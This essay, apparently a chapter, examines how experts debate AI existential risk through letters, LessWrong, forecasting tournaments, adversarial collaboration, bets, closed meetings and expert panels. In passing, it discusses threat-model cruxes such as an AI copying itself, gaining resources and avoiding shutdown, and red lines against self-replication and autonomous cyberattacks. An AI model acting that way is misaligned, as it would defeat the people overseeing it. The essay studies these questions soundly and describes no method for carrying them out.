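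In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) awards points to both men. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points" and observes that the two agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Their positions are closer than their tone suggests, but the parody overstates their agreement. According to IT之家, Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, while Pinker wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously but thinks doomsday stories don't help prevent them.

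Quillette estimates that Pinker's first letter takes 8 minutes to read and his second 52. Few of the people who saw the quarrel on X probably read the whole exchange. Four days after the second letter, Pinker discussed the subject on a podcast. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, presents the discussion as a chance to scrutinise the arguments of people who say AI could kill us all. Anyone who listens to the podcast without reading the letters will know Pinker's side much better than Alexander's.

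Neither man has said that the other's letters changed his estimate. Pinker did make a real concession about language models, but he made it before Alexander replied, so he probably changed his mind because of the models themselves. A less public correspondence had more effect. The writer Richard Hanania exchanged emails with Pinker after publishing an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania says his conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson shifted his views quite a bit. He already leaned towards their side and knew them both, so they had an easier job than Alexander did.

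### How the forums work

Letters depend on two people being willing to write them, whereas the forum LessWrong is a permanent place for long arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2009, and much of the early thinking about existential risk from AI appeared there. Posts often run to several thousand words, and the comments can be essays too. A moderator checks a newcomer's first contribution before it appears.

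LessWrong also ranks posts, using members' votes and the age of the post. Votes give each post or comment a score called karma, which also accumulates for its author. Members can cast normal or strong votes, and those with more karma have more voting power. A strong vote counts for 1 point from a new member, 6 from a member with 1,000 karma, and 10 from a member with 25,000.

Suppose twelve new members upvote a comment criticising a famous member's argument, and two veterans with 25,000 karma each vote strongly against it. The comment ends up at 12 − 20 = −8, although six times as many people liked it as disliked it. The weights protect the site from newcomers who arrive after a post goes viral and don't know the site's standards. They also let members whom the community already admires decide which new comments and writers gain standing. This does little harm if those members are right about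 AI, but if they share a mistake, the voting system will tend to hide the comments that point it out.

Since June 2022, LessWrong has partly separated quality from agreement by letting members vote twice on each comment, once on its quality and once on whether they agree with it. A comment might score +40 for quality and −25 for agreement, so readers can see that members think it is wrong but worth reading. Only the quality score affects where the comment appears. X has no button for that opinion, and a like there could signal either quality or agreement. LessWrong posts don't have the separate agreement vote, and members may still give higher quality scores to comments they agree with. Researchers could check for this bias by comparing how members and outside specialists rate the quality of the same comments on both sides of a dispute.

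LessWrong also holds an annual review in which members nominate posts from the year before, review them and vote on which have held up. Turner's criticism of the 2019 Facebook thread came from one of these reviews. Social media feeds have no equivalent. Many of the people who read the original post still visit the site a year later, so a correction has a reasonable chance of reaching them, and reviewers can consider what has happened since. But the annual review is far too slow to stop an error that people are repeating this week.

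The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team opened in 2018, is stricter. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly. The posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. Forum members can move good comments to the Forum, so an outsider's strong objection can appear there if a member notices it.

Pinker made the best-known complaint about this world in 2023. In a passage quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that discussions of the existential threat from AI had become disconnected from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and even "real AI". He described a community that starts with a few assumptions and adds one dubious step after another. If eight independent steps are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 17%. But this counts against a conclusion only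 if the conclusion depends on every step. People who worry about AI often reply that there are several routes to disaster, in which case the optimists' view also depends on many things going right.

The forum does reward some kinds of dissent. In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied with a list of points where he agreed and disagreed. Both are among the most upvoted posts in the site's history, which would be unlikely if readers simply deferred to Yudkowsky. This only partly answers Pinker, though, because Christiano had worked on alignment for years and shared many of Yudkowsky's assumptions. A psychologist or historian who rejected those assumptions would have to explain her position from the beginning, probably to readers who thought they had heard it before.

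She would also have to learn the vocabulary, including terms such as instrumental convergence, which most of the AI experts in Field's survey knew only by name or not at all. Turner argued in a 2024 post that some terms in alignment research are harmful because they suggest conclusions. In reinforcement learning, the "reward" is a number that guides how training changes the model. The name makes it natural to assume that the model will want rewards, but whether the trained model wants anything is a separate question. People can argue for a long time about what a machine will do to get its reward without noticing that they have assumed it wants one.

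Long, qualified writing also causes problems outside the community. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complains that a threat of extinction can get lost in paragraphs of dry qualifiers. His example is a lengthy post on X by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put the probability at maybe 20% that AI misalignment would disrupt ordinary life within a year, because of deaths, enslavement, major wars or similar events. Wennerberg also describes a talk by a left-wing critic of technology, where he asked why activists against data centres and activists against extinction have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. One audience's reaction doesn't measure public opinion, and by November 2026 many people were taking such warnings seriously. But he identifies a conflict between the tests. Shlegeris's number and deadline make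 his claim more precise than the protesters' slogan, "AI will kill us all", but people remember the slogan.

### Why Turner left

Alex Turner used LessWrong heavily and then gave it up. Shapira interviewed him in 2026 and introduced him as one of the site's highest-karma users, with about ten times Shapira's own score. Turner says the site was central to his career and to how he saw the world from about 2018 until early 2023. He discovered it by searching for the best Harry Potter fan fiction, which led him to a novel by Yudkowsky. During his doctorate it was his intellectual community, and he felt better understood by the people he met through it.

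In late 2021 Turner thought there was about an 80 to 85% chance of doom if anyone built AGI. Early the next year Quintin Pope joined the alignment reading group that Turner ran at Oregon State University and started sending him long Google Docs. Turner found them far-fetched at first. As he read on, he decided Pope had spotted real confusions in the usual arguments, and he began to doubt that alignment was as hard as people on the forum claimed.

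Turner says that Yudkowsky got some points about alignment wrong and then didn't acknowledge it. If Turner is right, the forum failed the fifth test with its most prominent member, who had every opportunity to change an estimate for a stated reason. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he hasn't been shown to be wrong. One of them, Shapira, accepts Turner as an expert but remains much less optimistic about alignment than Turner. No voting system can make someone concede, but the forum's system didn't silence Turner either. He received a great deal of karma, and the voting power that comes with it, during years when he was publishing his doubts.

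Where he changed his mind seems most telling. The arguments that persuaded him were long and written, as they would have been on LessWrong, but they came privately from someone he knew and could question in person. Hanania's views shifted in a similar way. These are only two people describing their own reasoning, and many others may have changed their minds while reading a forum without telling anyone.

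### Two long disputes

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky and Hanson both wrote. In late 2008 they argued there for weeks about how advanced AI would arrive, in a series of posts later collected in a book of several hundred pages.

Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might find a way for its system to improve itself, and that the system could then go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in a very short time, leaving everyone else unable to catch up. Hanson thought that no project would get so far ahead, because innovation comes from many small improvements spread over many firms that trade with and copy one another. He still expected enormous change, and compared it to the inventions of farming and industry, each of which had made the economy grow many times faster. He thought the most likely cause would be software copies of human brains.

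The debate made clear where Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed but didn't lead them to agree, and years later Hanson still wrote that he found the case for a sudden local explosion unconvincing. Both expected growth at speeds that most economists would have dismissed, but they disagreed mainly about whether it would be concentrated in one place. They also disagreed about evidence. Hanson distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested against ordinary cases, and preferred ideas economists had already used to explain past growth. Yudkowsky thought the past offered no close comparison with a mind that redesigns itself.

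Events since have not clearly favoured either of them. Several rich companies lead AI with similar methods and catch up with each other within months, which looks more like the world Hanson described. But the breakthrough came from general learning programs, not copied brains, and the companies now say AI is speeding up their own research. The two men made few predictions with dates and probabilities in 2008, so each can still argue that the record supports him.

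In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, tried something similar with more participants. He and his colleague Nate Soares argued with Christiano, Richard Ngo and other researchers in a private chat, and MIRI published the edited transcripts on the two forums. The participants could write at length, stop to think and return days later. Readers commented after the transcripts were published, so they could check the arguments without the participants having to perform for an audience.

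Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mainly about how gradual the change would be. Christiano expected the world economy to double in four years before it ever doubled in one. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than in any year on record, so people would have an unmistakable warning. Yudkowsky thought AI could become lethal while economic statistics still looked fairly normal.

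That question may not be answered until it is too late to be useful, so Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that could be settled sooner. This was surprisingly hard, because each thought his view was compatible with most of what might happen in the next few years. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached it, solving five of the six problems.

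An observer who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, a weight of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. If no AI had won gold, that weight would have been about 48%. But it applies to their judgement of progress in mathematics. An earlier gold than expected is consistent with fast, gradual improvement in AI, and is little evidence of whether the economy will give warning. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem by then, and in 2025 that problem was the one both systems missed.

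This is a small result for so many pages, but in 2021 the two of them wrote down a disagreement that later events could settle, and four years later events settled it. Neither the Munk Debate nor Pinker and Alexander's letters have produced anything comparable.

### A joint statement

Experts can also write down what they agree on. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread and change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Readers treated the two as rival predictions, and the two groups argued with each other in public. In November, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the first group signed an article with Narayanan and Kapoor in the magazine Asterisk that set out their common ground.

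They included only statements that all five accepted. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure or make important decisions, and that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. They expected models to soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks but still fail at some mundane tasks. They wanted companies to be more open about what they build, and governments to watch for secret attempts to automate AI research.

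The most useful part concerned the word "normal". The five agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, which could do roughly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. There is then no point in arguing about whether AI is normal, but they still disagree about when strong AGI will come and how fast people will put it to use, and both sides can look for evidence on that. A debate on a motion like "AI is a normal technology" would have hidden the agreement, because the teams would have had to take opposite sides.

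Authors who disagree can always produce a joint statement by choosing vaguer words, and "at least as big as the internet" could describe very different outcomes. The article gives no probabilities, and since it sets out common ground, it doesn't test whether either side can answer the other's best argument. Its authors also didn't represent every view, since none of them thought that AI was useless or that a catastrophe was certain. But the agreement seems to have been genuine. Kapoor was still taking much the same position ten months later, when he appeared on NBC after Coxon's resignation.

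### Peer review

Scientists usually settle technical claims in writing through peer review, in which other specialists read a paper and advise an editor or committee whether to publish it. Most AI research goes to conferences. NeurIPS, for example, takes papers in May and announces its decisions in September, which is faster than a typical academic journal but slower than a forum or social media feed.

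Peer review decisions are also fairly inconsistent. In 2014 NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on roughly 35%. Referees are probably better at catching outright errors than at picking the most interesting of the sound papers, which is much of what a selective conference asks them to do.

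*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that began in 2022, tries to avoid that problem. Authors can submit at any time, and the journal aims to decide within about two months. Anyone can read the referees' comments on accepted papers. The journal asks referees whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, but not whether the work is important. That standard would suit much of the dispute about AI risk, such as whether a particular test shows deception. It would be less useful for an estimate of the chance of extinction, because nobody has agreed on what evidence would support one. A referee could still insist that the author define the event and show how the number follows from the premises.

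Peer review can check a result about AI risk, but readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from it about real systems. Turner circulated a draft of his theorem about instrumental convergence in December 2019 and published it at NeurIPS two years later. Referees could check the mathematics, so skeptics no longer had to take the claim on trust. The proof was correct, but it is about machines that behave optimally for their objectives. Turner himself later warned people against applying it directly to trained models, which may not behave optimally for any objective.

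Journals can also publish an argument in full. In 2019 the online journal *Distill* invited researchers to comment on a much-discussed paper about why small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a vision system. Several of them ran new experiments for their comments. *Distill* published the comments together with the authors' replies, so readers could see both in one place. The subject was technical and nobody's company was at stake, which must have helped. The format took the volunteer editors a lot of work, and *Distill* stopped publishing new papers in 2021, partly because they were burnt out.

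A journal devoted to alignment can choose referees who already know the field, so authors don't have to explain instrumental convergence to each new reader. Many of those referees will have learned the subject on LessWrong. Pinker's complaint would apply to the journal too, unless its editors also asked psychologists, economists and biologists to review the papers that rely on claims about minds, markets or germs.

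## Structured disagreement: tournaments, joint studies, closed meetings and expert panels

A forecasting tournament asks everyone the same defined question and has them answer with a number. A referee can make an author define an event, but nobody asks the referee how likely it is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its research director, the economist Ezra Karger, explains why in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says policy debates assume that these risks are large enough to matter, but it is very hard to find people who state the belief they are starting from.

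### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed teams. Finally, they saw another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts.

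The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant years they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other forecasters will say. The hope is that trying to guess careful people's answers will make forecasters think carefully about the question. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so the scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

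| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups' forecasts of extinction by 2100 differed about eightfold, and discussion did little to change that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

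Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between superforecasters and experts. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who responded put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225% in the tournament. Experts went from 2% to 6%, so the difference narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold. The groups agreed much more on what to do. Both would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing such disasters and of 100 new researchers.

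Karger and colleagues suggest that the deadlock may have arisen because people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon embarrass them by proving them wrong. Their evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Those forecasts also fit an honest belief that the danger begins when AI surpasses people, since someone who expects that in 2045 has no reason to forecast anything alarming for 2024. The overestimate is harder to explain that way, although people of all opinions tend to think others agree with them.

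The format may also be partly to blame. The tournament had no ranked feed, but it kept some of what makes arguing online frustrating. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread the persuasion over 59 questions when he wanted to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He remembers one clear success, with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, and the other person came to think the problem might be solvable. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. A third doubted that he had ever changed his mind in a comment thread.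 A reader of the full report noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Scott Alexander, who read the results but didn't take part, did change his estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he writes that he had put extinction from AI at 33%, and that the tournament troubled him because he couldn't accuse its participants of bad incentives or of not understanding probability. He moved to 20–25% but couldn't bring himself to go lower, partly because he found the sceptical arguments McCluskey reported poor. Pinker probably took the "between one in five and one in three" that he later criticised from these figures. Alexander changed his estimate for a stated reason, as the fifth test requires, and he did so in response to a table of numbers.

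### How the early forecasts turned out

By late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI had improved faster than either group expected. The figures below, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, show the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

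| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four questions aren't independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all four results together. If they amount to a single surprise, an observer who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts by only two or three to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be correct only if the questions were independent.

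Expecting rapid change didn't help everywhere. Experts on climate technology thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters thought $4.50. It cost $7.50. Over all the short-run questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. (Taking the median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual.)

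The institute also checked whether the most accurate people were more or less worried about the long run, and found practically no relationship, so a good track record does not identify whom to trust about 2100. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

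### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree study their disagreement together and settle in advance what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and other people who knew AI well, whom the researchers expected to put that chance above 10%. The researchers began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for the project.

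The sceptics started with a reading list on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator running it. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes together. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

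| Median answer, unless stated | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of answers at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
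| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The gap between the medians had shrunk from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but little of the change was due to debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because officials and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they would have noticed without the project. Only one mentioned a better understanding of the evidence, about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

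The rest of the table shows more agreement. Both groups thought that very powerful AI was likely this century and that there was a high chance of severe harm over a thousand years, counting a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics spread the danger over many centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. A sceptic who wants careful regulation of AI may therefore have more in common with the concerned group than readers would guess from her 0.12% estimate. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk was far too high.

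The two sides also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species reached their continent. It's hard to see what experiment would show which starting point fits AI better.

### What a crux is worth

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. They turned the most promising into precise questions and assigned probabilities to them. To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each person could expect to learn from the answer.

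Their example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If this happens, her estimate will rise to 28%. If not, it will fall to 15.7%. These figures have to balance:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

If they averaged 22%, Alice would expect to raise her estimate later, and ought to raise it now.

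The calculation scores a forecast by taking the logarithm, to base 10, of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Someone who was certain and right scores 0, and everyone else scores below that. A forecaster who gives the catastrophe a probability *p* should expect this score:

expected score = *p* × log *p* + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *p*)

| What Alice knows | Chance of this | Her estimate | Her expected score |
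|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | | 20% | −0.2173 |
| An AI showed these abilities | 35% | 28% | −0.2575 |
| No AI showed them by 2030 | 65% | 15.7% | −0.1888 |

Once she knows the answer, her expected score averages 0.35 × (−0.2575) + 0.65 × (−0.1888), or −0.2128. The value of the crux is the improvement, 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would raise her score to 0, an improvement of 0.2173, so the crux provides about 2% of the improvement that certainty would. Even so, it would have ranked near the top for the concerned group.

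The method gives little value to dramatic events that hardly anyone expects. Suppose Alice would raise her estimate to 90% after some terrible accident, but gives the accident a chance of one in a thousand. The question of whether it will happen would be worth only about 0.0005, a ninth as much as the question about copying and shutdown. An event also has no value if the estimate would be the same whether or not it happened. The median member of each group would have learned nothing about existential risk from whether AI sped up American economic growth by 2030, or whether governments required tests before companies release models. People argue about both questions constantly on X, and they may be good subjects for other reasons.

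One of the best shared cruxes was whether an organisation such as METR would find before 2030 that an AI could spread by itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates of AI risk from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate from about 0.1% to 1%.

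Sceptics couldn't have expected their estimates to move much, because they started so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1% or higher, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for her whole estimate. The small values therefore don't show that the sceptics were stubborn.

Most other good cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared most about whether alignment research succeeds, and the sceptics about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AIs seeking power. An expert who wants to persuade a sceptic should therefore probably spend less time on theory and more on incidents. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for, even if it doesn't meet the exact terms of the METR question. Asking the same 22 people for their estimates again would be an easy way to test whether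 such evidence changes their views as they said it would.

One of the most informative questions for each group was whether people like them would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and respected alignment researchers for the concerned. This could be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that she has seen good evidence. It also means that a sceptic on X who mostly argues with Yudkowsky's followers is talking to the people least likely to listen to her or change her mind.

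### How much to blame the platform

The participants in this project had weeks to think, were paid for their time and weren't competing for reposts. Moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative. The two sides also understood each other fairly well. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for the other's view, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Some sceptics even included instrumental convergence. Yet the two groups' estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

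This counts strongly against the idea that experts would agree about AI risk if they stopped arguing on social media. It also counts against the popular view that one side hasn't heard the other's case. Scholars in other fields report similar results from working with opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those surveyed said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

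Social media platforms may still be partly responsible. The researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, and people with firm views may be the least likely to change them. Eight weeks of good conversation also can't undo years in which each side chose its friends and reading, some of it through feeds. The project had no comparison group that argued over the same questions on X. Such a group might have ended up further apart, or just as far apart and much angrier.

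Debate is also useful for more than reaching agreement. In the project, the claims were precise, the participants could state each other's arguments, and they found out which cruxes mattered and roughly how much. Most of the recorded exchanges on Twitter achieved none of this. A better venue probably improves people's understanding of a disagreement much more than it reduces the disagreement. Critics of X therefore have a better case that it hides why experts disagree than that its defects explain the disagreement itself.

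Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) present the study as a test of the limits of adversarial collaboration in its peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. One limit is that nobody could show the participants who was right. Bets deal with that problem when the answer will come soon enough.

### Betting on AI

Two people who want to bet must agree on the event, the deadline and who will judge it. Settling these terms is often the most useful part of a bet, because it forces both sides to make vague claims specific. In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten tasks such as writing a prize-worthy book or a large program without bugs. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. Judged on money alone, Brundage's side is worth taking only with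 at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000). An outsider can learn more from those terms than from hundreds of posts about whether deep learning is "hitting a wall".

But the odds are only a rough guide to what the bettors believe. Someone may risk money to get attention or make a point, and paying $20,000 to charity is much easier for some people than for others. Bets also tend to be about questions that a judge can decide, which may leave out what the two sides care about most.

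Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, so the usual solution is to pay them in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

The terms of the bet reveal very little about anyone's p(doom). Accepting them would imply that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above 50% if he valued money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, but he might have preferred to have the money sooner. For him, the bet is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. A bank charging 2% above inflation would be owed only $129 in 2030, and it too would go unpaid if everybody died. A pessimist who can borrow cheaply therefore has no financial reason to take the bet, however sure of doom he is, and someone who badly needs cash might take it without believing in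 doom at all.

Experts can bet on the cruxes of their disagreement instead of on extinction itself. For example, two experts could bet on whether an AI will show by 2030 that it can avoid shutdown. In most of the futures they imagine, both would be alive to settle the bet. As with the Olympiad forecasts by Christiano and Yudkowsky, the result would test their views about AI's abilities, but it would bear on extinction only as far as the crux does.

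### Closed meetings

Bets work because they are public, but other formats rely on privacy so that people can try out an idea or admit a doubt without being quoted on social media. The Curve, a conference first held in Berkeley in November 2024, brings together AI company staff, safety advocates, sceptics, officials and journalists. It follows the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it or who was there.

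A speaker can still choose to publish his own words, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did after the conference in October 2025. In his talk, Clark said he was deeply afraid and compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and finds, when the light goes on, that they are real creatures. Soon after he posted the text, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. The dispute on X was about Anthropic's motives, whereas people in the room in Berkeley could have asked Clark what evidence had frightened him.

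There is no record of the closed meetings, so we can't tell whether the arguments made there were better than those made in public. The accounts we have come mostly from people who enjoyed the meetings. The location may also affect who feels comfortable speaking. The Curve has met at Lighthaven, a venue run by the organisation behind LessWrong, where a safety researcher is likely to have more friends than a sceptic.

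Since October 2023, leading scientists from China and Western countries have met privately for a few days at a time at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, then signed a public statement. They include Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another rules out autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

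Closed meetings suit a subject on which Chinese and American readers can understand the same post very differently. Outsiders can also use the resulting joint statement to ask a signatory whether the break-in at Hugging Face crossed the red line on cyberattacks, although the word "serious" leaves the signatory room to say it didn't. But a joint statement doesn't show what the signatories argued about, or whether anyone changed their mind. The organisers also choose whom to invite, and scientists who already take the danger seriously will agree on red lines more easily than a group that included LeCun.

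Supporters of such meetings often cite the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. The year before, biologists led by Paul Berg had asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, mostly scientists, then met for several days to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and to put off the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

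Asilomar was more open than meetings held under the Chatham House Rule. Reporters attended and could name speakers, but they agreed not to publish until the meeting ended. The scientists could therefore argue for days without reacting to headlines, and the public could later read who had said what. A similar delay seems a good compromise for some meetings on AI, at least for speakers who wouldn't risk their jobs by being named.

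The precedent is weaker as a model for reaching decisions. The organisers kept biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda, which made agreement easier. Biologists could also test their fears with weakened bacteria, and many scientists needed grants from the agency that made the rules. AI companies pay for their own research, so no agency can enforce rules on them by threatening to withdraw grants.

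Privacy does the most harm when the people in the room hold power. If a chief executive admits privately that his company can't control its next model and then tells legislators that everything is fine, the other participants can't expose the contradiction without breaking the Chatham House Rule. Very little is lost when two academics discuss a theorem privately. The case for secrecy should therefore depend on who is speaking, and it is strongest for junior staff.

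Meeting organizers could publish more without naming anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues quoted their participants under invented names and printed each person's estimates from before and after the study. The Curve's organizers could ask every attendee for an estimate and a crux on the first and last days, then publish the answers anonymously. Outsiders could then see whether anyone had changed their mind without learning who.

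### A report by a hundred experts

The International AI Safety Report names its contributors. Governments commissioned it around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contribute. Some thirty countries, the United Nations and other international bodies nominate people to an advisory panel. The report summarises the research and makes no policy recommendations.

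It mainly records dissent by describing the disagreement in the text. The 2025 edition explains that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. The interim version also had a section for differing views, in which the panel's Irish member worried that the report's language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did.

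The passage on loss of control is accurate, and it is fairer to sceptics than most threads on X. But it is hard to use, because a reader can't tell whether the experts who find the danger implausible are half of the group or two people, what probability counts as "modest", or what evidence would change anyone's mind. Everyone on the panel can accept the sentence because it doesn't commit them to anything. The joint statement by Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their colleagues had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

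Expert panels that seek consensus can obscure important disagreements, as happened in climate science. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't agree on how to estimate it. The text mentioned the omission, but many readers remembered only the numbers. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the panel, in seeking consensus, had played down the most important possibility, and that such panels should give more space to disagreements. A consensus in the AI report could likewise hide a serious case that the risk is very high or that the whole idea is confused.

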